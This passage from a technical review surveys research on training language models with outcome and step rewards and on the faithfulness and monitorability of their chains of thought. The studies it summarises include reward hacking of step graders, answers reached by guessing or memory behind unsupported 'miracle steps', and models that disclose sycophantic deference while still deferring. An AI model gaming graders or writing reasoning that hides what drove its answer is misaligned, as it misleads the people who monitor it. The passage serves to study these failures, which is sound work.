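Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the grader's score from the reward in *Beyond Correctness*. Their method, PROF, generates more solutions than the model will train on and uses the grader's scores to help select which to keep.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a question, 10 right and 6 wrong, and will train on 8. PROF averages each solution's step scores and subtracts a penalty if the solution has only one step or far too many. It keeps the 4 right solutions with the highest resulting scores and the 4 wrong ones with the lowest. (Another version picks the wrong ones at random.) Training then uses only the outcome reward, so GRPO gives each right solution +1 and each wrong one −1.

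PROF thus drops correct answers whose steps the grader scores low, and wrong answers with mostly sound steps, instead of penalizing them. It also avoids the weakness of gating just described. If all 16 solutions are correct, the 8 it keeps all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the grader's scores for them.

Selection still pressures the model to write for the grader. A right answer written to score well with the grader displaces a plainer one, and over many updates the model will write more like the solutions that are kept. PROF limits this pressure because only the order of the scores matters, and only within a group that contains both right and wrong answers. Once a solution has been selected, the model gains nothing by raising its score further.

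PROF can be usefully compared with an ordinary blended reward because both used the same grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues' model had gamed. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 47.3% with the blended reward, which added the average step score, and 51.7% with PROF. Under the blended reward, solutions grew uncontrollably long and repetitive. With a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter grader, PROF still reached 50.5% to 51.0%.

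These averages cover 16 attempts at each question, so they are steadier than Cheng and colleagues' single-attempt results. The result depended on which answers PROF filtered. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, filtering only the right answers raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.4%, but filtering both right and wrong answers lowered it to 22.7%. Ye and colleagues suggest leaving the wrong answers unfiltered when the grader is less reliable or is scoring unfamiliar text. PROF also needs more computation per update, because it discards some of the solutions the model generates, but it kept a lead of almost 2 points when the team equalized the amount of computation.

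Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they also examined the steps. They had Anthropic's Claude check solutions with right answers for logical or arithmetic errors, and it found errors in 26% of those written by the untrained model. Their filter removed 66% of these flawed solutions, but it discards half of all solutions with right answers, so a random filter would have removed about 50%. Among the solutions kept, the flawed share falls from 26% to about 18%, a useful but modest improvement in the training data.

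Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the trained GRPO model's right answers and 6% of the trained PROF model's. If the two audits are comparable, plain outcome training explains most of the decline from 26%, and the step grader lowers the share slightly further. Ding and colleagues, however, found that outcome training left the flawed share near 30%. The studies used different models, questions and judges, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

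In a second test, the team took problems that both models had solved and generated eight new continuations from each step. Continuations from the PROF model's steps reached the right answer more often on all five benchmarks. This test measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, and the first line of the lucky lamp solution would also score highly on it.

The audit by Ye and colleagues measures whether the reasoning steps are correct, though they call it a measure of faithfulness. They used Claude to check the text for errors but did not alter any step to see whether the answer changed.

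### Miracle steps and problem-specific rubrics

General step graders miss some failures because they apply the same standard to every problem. Mang and colleagues focused on one such failure, the "miracle step," in which a solution goes wrong or stalls and then the correct result appears without support. In one of their examples, the model sets up a false equation, solves it to get $x = -827$, and then writes the correct answer, $x = 73$, on the next line.

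To find out where the 73 comes from, the researchers made an outcome-trained model with 4 billion parameters answer without any reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. By chance, 64 guesses at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems where it had written a miracle step, against 63% of those where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning.

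Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some of these answers before reinforcement learning began. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and that easy problems or clever guessing could contribute. A list of 64 candidates is also a lenient test. For one problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which suggests an informed estimate more than memorization. In either case, the model had some access to the answer without the written derivation, and an outcome reward reinforces using that access.

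To address this, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems. Each rubric gave points for specific actions, such as stating a restriction on a variable or showing that a set of cases is complete, and had to accept any valid method. Gemini then used the rubrics to mark many solutions, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the Rubric Reward Model, to predict those marks. The predicted mark, divided by ten, replaced the outcome reward entirely.

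A rubric of this kind should resist some crude tricks. If every point is tied to a particular part of the original problem, appending another problem or a pleasantry earns nothing, although announcing a strategy might still earn a single point. The trained grader was also better than a general step grader at identifying right answers reached through flawed reasoning, with an F1 score (which combines missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.38. Even so, 17.6% of the right answers it gave full marks had flawed reasoning.

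On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and, in Gemini's judgment, sound. This share was 26.7% with outcome-only training and 62.6% with the rubric reward. The share with any right answer, sound or not, also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so the model solved more problems as well as justifying its answers better. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked operations, such as dividing by a possible zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions leave more room for mistakes.

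Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the scores used to train the grader and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that Gemini rates highly. Human annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 859 correct answers and agreed with 88% of them. Where they disagreed, Gemini was usually stricter than the annotators, and it was no more lenient towards the rubric-trained model.

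The difference is smaller when the comparison uses only the annotators' labels and leaves Gemini out. The annotators found flaws in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers (33%) and in 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 (38%), a gap that could be chance. The models differed more clearly in how many right answers had no flaws, with 304 for the rubric-trained model and 251 for the outcome-trained one. On this evidence, the rubric reward helped the model solve more problems without flaws, but about a third of its right answers were still flawed.

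The drop in miracle steps needs further qualification because Mang and colleagues counted error types only among solutions to which Gemini had given less than full marks under the rubric. They reasoned that a rubric reward can't correct a flaw the rubric doesn't detect. But a model gaming the rubric would write flawed solutions that receive full marks, and the counts exclude those solutions.

The study measured accuracy and step correctness. It also tested the outcome-trained model, but not the rubric-trained one, on answering without reasoning. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it shows what the model can do without written steps. A model that recalls an answer and then writes a complete derivation towards it would satisfy any rubric. Training could therefore have removed miracle steps by teaching the model either to derive its answers or to fill in the missing lines.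 Running the same test on the rubric-trained model would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

### Step rewards that didn't help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report that step rewards failed on two tasks that seem well suited to them. In one, a model reads a list of statements such as "6 tuna poke bowls cost 124 dollars more than 5 chicken shawarmas" and must work out the price of one dish through a chain of 5 to 14 steps. The team removed a link from the chain in half the questions, so the right answer to those is "Unknown". The other task is similar but uses chains of logical rules.

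With plain GRPO, all three models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which is right half the time. The team tried to improve on this with many kinds of step reward. They divided solutions into steps by sentence, by line or with explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language model, by matching intermediate prices against the correct ones, or by measuring the model's uncertainty, and combined these scores with the outcome reward in several ways. None of these rewards gave any model a useful signal on either task.

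Gaming a learned grader can't be the whole explanation, because matching prices against known values requires no learned grader. At least one model could also learn the task, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99% on the price questions when the team inserted one correct solution into every group. A more likely cause is that the models solved under 1% of the answerable price questions before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no correct chains to strengthen. But partial credit for early steps is supposed to help in this situation, so the failure counts against the usual argument for step rewards.

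The result appears in an appendix without figures, so it is hard to say how strongly it counts. Readers can't tell whether the scores rose while accuracy did not, as happens in gaming, or never rose at all. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not the quality of the steps. They add that any step reward that looked plausible was specific to one task, a limitation shared by rubrics written for individual problems.

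Liu and colleagues write in their survey that it is still debated whether reinforcement learning needs step graders. One reason they give is that step scores can often be derived from outcomes, and may then add little information. This applies most to graders that estimate the chance of success, because a policy trained on outcomes already receives much of the information in their labels.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding steps instead of final answers raised accuracy but lowered step correctness. The step reward for its half-billion-parameter model was the share of steps whose calculation matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. On grade-school problems, the model trained only on this reward answered 63.7% correctly, against 53.8% for one trained on final answers. The abstract says step rewards also produced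 more valid steps, but the paper's results contradict this.

| Training | Final answers right | Reasoning valid, out of 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 25 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Step reward only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% step reward, 10% outcome reward | 61.1% | 27 |

The step reward alone gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning of the four. It rewards matching calculations but not connecting them, so a model can get the reward with correct sums that don't form an argument. Shifting a tenth of the weight to the final answer restored validity and lowered accuracy slightly, much as a few known answers stabilized Cheng and colleagues' training. But combining outcome and step rewards didn't always help. A model with 90% of the weight on the answer and 10% on the steps got only 49.3% right, below the model trained on answers alone.

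Each row comes from a single training run of a very small model, and with 45 questions the gap between 18 and 10 could be chance. The fall from 25 to 10 is less likely to be chance. If it also occurs in larger models, a step reward can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse, so the higher accuracy reported for PURE and ReCode is not evidence that their reasoning steps improved.

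## Experiments that reward only the final answer

A step reward has to improve on the results of an outcome reward alone. Two studies of that baseline suggest opposite conclusions, one by Yu and colleagues and the other, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia.

### Two measures of whether reasoning matters

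To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut a chain of thought short and force the model to answer at once. Suppose the full chain has $T$ tokens and ends in the answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to $y$ after reading the question and the first $k$ tokens of the chain. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

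Each term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability $p_k$ and one with probability $p_T$. The deep-thinking ratio uses the same distance.

For simplicity, this example cuts the worked lamp solution only after each quarter. The model might give 48 a probability of 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and finally 0.95. With logarithms to base 2, the divergences from the final value are 0.62, 0.48, 0.14 and 0, so CIR is 0.31. The after-the-fact solution has the same text, but its model gives 48 a high probability from the start. The values might be 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives a CIR of about 0.002.

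The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns an outside reader. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the reasoning and add nothing. GPT-4o-mini answers once with the question in view, giving $a_1$, and once without it, giving $a_2$. The chain's score is

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}[a_1 = a_2],$$

which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

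The worked solution should score 1, because a reader who has never seen the question can still get 48 from "4 × 12". The padded solution should score 0, because it never combines its numbers. A chain can leave out steps and still score 1, so a low SR is more informative than a high one.

Neither measure checks whether the steps are true, and the lucky solution, which adds vans to crates, would do well on both. CIR may also be a little too high for a model that always writes out its reasoning, because such a model might answer badly when interrupted, whatever the chain contains.

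### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles such as rotating a matrix, solving small sudokus and finding points in a triangle. Each task had 20,000 training examples. The model could already follow instructions but had not been trained on verifiable rewards before.

CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the chain of reasoning almost anywhere barely changed the answer. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague list of the required operations. A Llama model of similar size, trained on a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

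To test whether the model needed its reasoning, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure ended high, the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. CIR and SR had therefore mostly declined on tasks where reasoning didn't help, which makes the decline less worrying as a loss of ability. But anyone who reads those chains to learn how the model reached its answer will still be misled.

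CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. The 50-point threshold describes these 40 tasks and probably does not apply generally. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low values on most tasks. At 7 billion parameters, SR generally improved, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

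### A few expert examples

The reasoning a model writes before training affects what it writes afterwards. Across the 40 tasks, the correlation between values before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the model's starting point. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then put it through the usual outcome training.

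| Expert examples | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

CIR and SR both kept rising during the outcome training, which rewarded neither. The same reward can therefore erode reasoning or strengthen it, depending on what the model writes at the start of that training. Accuracy levelled off near 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. But the examples also showed the model how to solve the puzzles, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence that relying on the chain is useful in itself. Yu and colleagues also raised CIR and SR without examples by adding them to the reward.

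### The argument that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues start from how often correct and incorrect chains succeed. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a correct chain reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that an incorrect chain does, and $p$ the share of chains that are correct. The average outcome reward is then $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's rescaling in a large group gives the two kinds of chain, on average,

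$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the average value is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones, so the update makes correct chains more likely. Suppose a fifth of the chains are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Correct chains then get +0.97 on average and incorrect ones −0.24. If incorrect chains instead reach the right answer 85% of the time, because it is easy to guess, the averages shrink to +0.12 and −0.03.

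These averages don't show that, in the first example, an incorrect chain that reaches the right answer gets +1.18, the same as a correct chain that does. Training therefore reinforces incorrect chains that reach the right answer and weakens those that don't, which should raise $\beta$. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

The theorem also allows for much flawed reasoning. At the start of the first example, 42% of solutions have right answers, and 18% have both a right answer and a correct chain. Suppose training eliminates the wrong answers without changing the proportion of right answers that have correct chains, as the formula for the KL penalty implies. The share of correct chains then rises from 20% to 0.18/0.42, or 43%, so most right answers still come from flawed reasoning. To raise the share of correct chains further,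 the model has to learn from other questions where the same flawed reasoning gives wrong answers.

### Requiring both the chain and the answer to be right

To test the argument, Wen and colleagues changed a standard measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gets the right answer. Earlier studies had found that, with a large enough $K$, an untrained model catches up with its trained version, which suggested that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers came from faulty chains. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the chain is correct too. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions meet both conditions, it equals

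$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Suppose 10 of 100 solutions have the right answer and 2 of those also have a correct chain of thought. With $K = 10$, Pass@K is 67% and CoT-Pass@K is 19%.

One experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each chain of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up with the DAPO-trained model under Pass@K. Under the stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning, the DAPO-trained model stayed ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the DAPO-trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

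Wen and colleagues also reran the training and checked solutions along the way. The share of right answers with correct reasoning chains rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier training questions was right, while a substantial fraction of the chains were still flawed. On the harder questions, accuracy improved faster than the quality of the reasoning. Ding and colleagues saw no comparable improvement in the model they trained.

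Evidence from very small models is harder to interpret. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were free of errors, against 0% for the untrained model. The 0% follows from their definition of coherence, which excludes any solution with a wrong answer. GPT-4o also classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled test set correctly. The small test in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* suggested the opposite.

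### When flawed reasoning succeeds as often

Wen and colleagues accept that $\alpha$ may not always exceed $\beta$, in which case outcome training can reinforce incorrect chains. They suggest that such cases may need human feedback or guidance from outside the model's own attempts.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derived a similar condition for individual steps. They studied a simplified model that already has a fixed set of skills and only has to learn which to use at each point. For each step, they define the task-advantage ratio

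$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step taken})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step not taken})}.$$

Outcome training makes the step more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct steps keep a sufficient advantage, training finds the correct chain, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length.

The lucky lamp solution shows how a false step can survive training. Adding and multiplying both give 4 when there are two vans and two crates, so rewarding the final answer favours neither method. A question with three vans would favour multiplying, which is one reason to train on varied problems.

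Rewarding only the final answer can even discourage a correct step. Suppose a weak model reaches the right answer 5% of the time after setting a problem up properly and 10% of the time when it guesses. The proper set-up succeeds half as often, so training teaches the model to guess. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can cause this kind of failure even when the correct chain of reasoning is very simple.

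Hard questions seem to produce such conditions in practice. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics and examined the questions each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. After training, the success rate was still below 10% on 17% to 30% of these questions, even though the model had sometimes answered them correctly and received the reward.

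GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. During training, the ratings rose on hard questions that the smallest model learned to solve and stayed low on many that it didn't. One question it didn't learn to solve was to find the volume of the region where $|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \le 8$ and no coordinate is negative. The model reached the correct answer, 32, by describing the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, calculating an area of 256 and multiplying it by 1/8 for no valid reason.

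Chen and colleagues found that neither giving every question the same number of right solutions in each batch nor removing the KL penalty helped the model learn the questions it was failing to learn. Right answers to these questions produced updates in unusual directions, so what the model learned from other questions didn't transfer to them. Rewarding flawed reasoning that reached right answers also failed to make those answers common, so the outcome reward mostly left the flawed reasoning unchanged. With longer training, reward on some of these questions suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test problems fell, which looks like memorization.

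### Guessing and checking on science problems

Larger models also reach right answers by questionable methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models solved problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The paper defines solution hacking as getting the right answer by searching, guessing or recalling it when the problem requires a derivation. Its detector, a vote among other language models, flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. On the two harder sets, the share of right answers flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

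Ren and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the hacks experts identified. But it also wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate solutions. At those error rates, the detector would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30% of all solutions, because below that level false alarms would outnumber misses. The expert sample overrepresented suspicious solutions, so the error rates may differ in ordinary use, but the reported rates for the better models could be too high.

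Some of the classifications are also debatable. One problem gives the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and found a set with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But every number has only one prime factorization, so any primes with the right product must be the correct ones. The steps can be true and the answer can depend on them, so this example fails neither step correctness nor faithfulness.

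Ren and colleagues told three models to give a rigorous derivation or decline to answer. The strictest version of this instruction cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of hacking fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. This suggests that the models often guessed when they had no derivation.

Outcome training could encourage that habit, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. Ren and colleagues offer this as a conjecture "without claiming causality", and they trained no models to test it. The rate fell with each newer version of GPT and Gemini they tested. It also fell across three versions of Claude Opus, then rose in the fourth. Developers change many things between versions, so these trends can't isolate the effect of the outcome reward.

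### Reasoning that becomes easier to monitor

For safety, it matters whether someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell what influenced its answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured this by adding hints to questions and having a second model, the monitor, judge from the chain of thought whether the hint had affected the answer. Their score is the share of affected answers that the monitor correctly flags, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly leaves unflagged.

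They trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters that could already write long chains. Within the first 300 steps, the best improvement in the score averaged 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.06 with science. After that, mathematics training lowered the score by 0.04 from its peak and science training added nothing, much like the plateau Anthropic had reported. The early figures use the highest score in each run, so chance probably inflates them somewhat. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with a higher score.

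As the score rose, the output became less random, and both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt. The answer tended to attend less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come mainly from stronger reliance on the reasoning.

But attention is weak evidence of what causes an answer, and a more direct test gave partly different results. When the conclusion at the end of a chain was changed, versions of the 4-billion-parameter model whose answers followed the change more often also tended to have higher monitoring scores. The link was less consistent in the smaller model. So the two may rise together even if neither causes the other.

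The difficulty of the training questions had a large effect. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics questions and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model answered the hard questions correctly too rarely to learn a consistent way of reasoning.

### Looking for changes inside the network

A model can give better answers without getting better at detecting errors internally. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from a single training run on verifiable rewards. They planted mistakes in the model's solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's activations.

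The classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 for this type of mistake, with no clear trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier, trained to tell early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 at the answer token and close to chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed what the model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

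First-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest version they examined had already trained for 200 steps, so the comparison could have missed an early change. Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve within the first 20 steps of their run, and Xiong and colleagues saw most of their gains in the first 300. Also, a classifier can detect information about an error without showing whether the model uses it.

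### One condition, several properties

Wen and colleagues' proof would work for properties other than correctness, and they apply it to length themselves. If long chains reach right answers more often than short ones, outcome training makes chains longer. The proof also roughly works for dependence, when some chains contain results that the model needs and others don't. Outcome training then favours the chains with those results to the extent that they raise the chance of a right answer.

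On many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, reasoning before answering brought no advantage, so the reward did not encourage the model to rely on its chain. On hard mathematics, reasoning helped a lot, and reliance increased. The correctness of the reasoning follows the same pattern. A flawed chain will rarely reach the right answer to an AIME problem unless the model remembers or can estimate it, but when the answer is easy to guess, flawed chains succeed almost as often as correct ones, so the reward barely favors correct reasoning. Mentioning a hint usually doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so changes in monitorability are probably side effects of other changes, which would explain why they depend so much on the data.

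Larger models may raise or lower the outcome-only baseline. When they start a chain correctly, they are more likely to finish it correctly, so training favours correct steps more strongly. But they can also answer more questions without writing any reasoning. On hard mathematics, an outcome-only run with a capable starting model may therefore already improve both the steps and the model's reliance on them, and a step reward has to improve on that result. On questions the model can answer directly, the outcome-only run may end with empty chains, and a step reward can look successful just by making the model write something relevant.

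## Experiments that reward faithfulness itself

A grader that only reads a model's reasoning can't reward the model for actually using it, so several teams have tested the model's behaviour during training and based the reward on the results. Some cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, while others planted a hint and checked whether the model mentioned it. Nearly all of these experiments raised the score they rewarded, so the scores they didn't reward are more informative about whether the reasoning became more faithful.

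### Rewards for dependence and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues added their measures of dependence (CIR) and sufficiency (SR) to the outcome reward, one at a time. With $r_{\text{out}}$ for the outcome reward, which runs from 0 to 1, the two training rewards were

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, they cut each chain at ten evenly spaced points for CIR instead of at every token. For SR, GPT-4o-mini was the outside reader for every solution during training. Of the weights they tried, a weight of 1.0 gave the best balance for both measures.

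Each reward raised its own measure well above what the outcome reward alone produced, and generally raised the other measure too. That second rise is the better evidence, because training did not reward it. Final accuracy stayed about the same. It looked slightly lower in the first CIR run, so the team trained three more models with a weight of 0.8 and sampled eight answers to each question. These models learned more slowly at first but eventually matched the outcome-only model. The team did not repeat the SR runs because the calls to GPT-4o-mini cost too much. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on puzzles the model could rarely solve.

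A model could game SR by copying the question into its chain, since the outside reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues also scored the chains with a stricter version of SR that removes every paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so copying can't explain all of them. But the stricter version doesn't test whether the steps are true. It may also miss some leaked answers, because the basic procedure deletes the model's answer only where the wording matches exactly.

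Sample solutions from the trained models show why reasoning must be tested separately for truth. When the task was to rotate a small matrix by 810 degrees, the outcome-trained model only described a procedure, and did so incorrectly, while the CIR- and SR-trained models wrote out the correct rotated matrix. But when the task was to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527, the CIR-trained model wrote a 25-digit string, although the number has 27 binary digits. It then counted 16 ones in that string, which has only 8.

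Another solution suggests how CIR can rise without any improvement in reasoning. The puzzle was to find how many swaps would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. The CIR-trained model wrote two lists of numbers unrelated to the puzzle and gave the answer 557. That number can't be guessed before it appears, so cutting the chain anywhere earlier changes the answer completely. If the number appears only in the last tenth of the chain, CIR is about 0.9 (using base-2 logarithms). A wrong answer of this kind then earns 0.9, compared with 1 for a right answer that doesn't depend on its chain and up to 1.9 for a right answer that does. A capable model therefore still gains most by reasoning properly, but a model that can't solve the puzzle gains by inventing numbers. Giving the CIR bonus only to right answers, as ReCode does with its step scores, would remove that incentive.

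### Rewards for disclosing an influence

CIR also misses omissions, because a model can rely on its chain and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a reward for disclosing such influences. The experiments insert either a random word or a phrase giving the user's opinion into a question. The reward is based on phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

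Suppose 100 insertions change 20 answers, and the model mentions the insertion in 16 of those 20 cases and in 8 of the other 80. The correlation is then

$$\phi = \frac{16 \times 72 - 4 \times 8}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 24 \times 76}} \approx 0.66.$$

A model that mentioned every insertion would show no correlation at all, so it can't game this measure by confessing to everything.

Two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, scored near zero before training and as high as 0.664 afterward on the kind of insertion used in training. Their scores reached 0.691 on unfamiliar question sets. Transfer between kinds of insertion was much weaker. Training the Llama model on random adverbs made it somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training it on opinions did not help with adverbs, and the Qwen model showed no transfer in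 either direction. The models seem to have learned to detect a particular kind of influence more than to report whatever influenced them.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) worked with much larger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), has four steps.

1. Add a cue to a two-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option, and have the model answer both with and without the cue.
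2. Give a second model, the simulator, the cued question with the first model's reasoning and answer. Have it predict what the first model answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
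4. Train the model to make faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's doughnut was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that most people would call the act wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again agreed with her. CST rewards only reasoning that reveals this deference, so it doesn't discourage the deference itself.

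On logical entailment questions, the simulator caught 12% of the answers that a cue changed before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. A model that had merely learned to blame every cue would have produced many more false alarms. A combined score for catches and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on the four main datasets. Describing the test to a model in its prompt helped much less than training did.

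Reinforcement learning contributed little to this improvement. When Hase and Potts dropped the rewriting step and rewarded the best of eight sampled solutions, the model needed more than ten hours to reach a score that it had reached in two hours with rewriting. On cues not used in training, the combined score was about 67% with reinforcement learning alone and 81% with rewriting. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged.

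The reward can also encourage a model to follow cues. Without the reasoning, the simulator usually predicts that the cue made no difference, so the reasoning can improve its prediction only when the cue did change the answer. Hase and Potts gave these cases five times the normal weight. They warn that a higher weight can make the model follow cues more often, because it gets the most reward when it follows a cue and says so. At a weight of five, the large models followed cues about as often as before.

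CST worked much less well when the cue was against an option, for example when a fake code comment marked it as incorrect. Training raised the combined score for these cues only from 53% to 57%, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model had fitted its training examples perfectly, so the problem was generalization.

Gains were also small when the second question differed in less predictable ways, for example by asking about a different object or reversing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the rise came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning. Training on cues didn't transfer to these questions. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, so the model had to guess which cue its reasoning should discuss. They conclude that CST is less effective when a model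 can't tell what it needs to explain. Admitting the influence of a visible hint is therefore much easier for a model than fully explaining its answer.

### Gains on one measure, losses on another

Each of these experiments trained a model towards one definition of faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one measure improves others. Their method, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for each question, scores them on one measure, and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest. The measures are too slow to compute during reinforcement learning, so the experiments leave out the repeated sampling and updating in which gaming usually develops. They still show what each measure favours.

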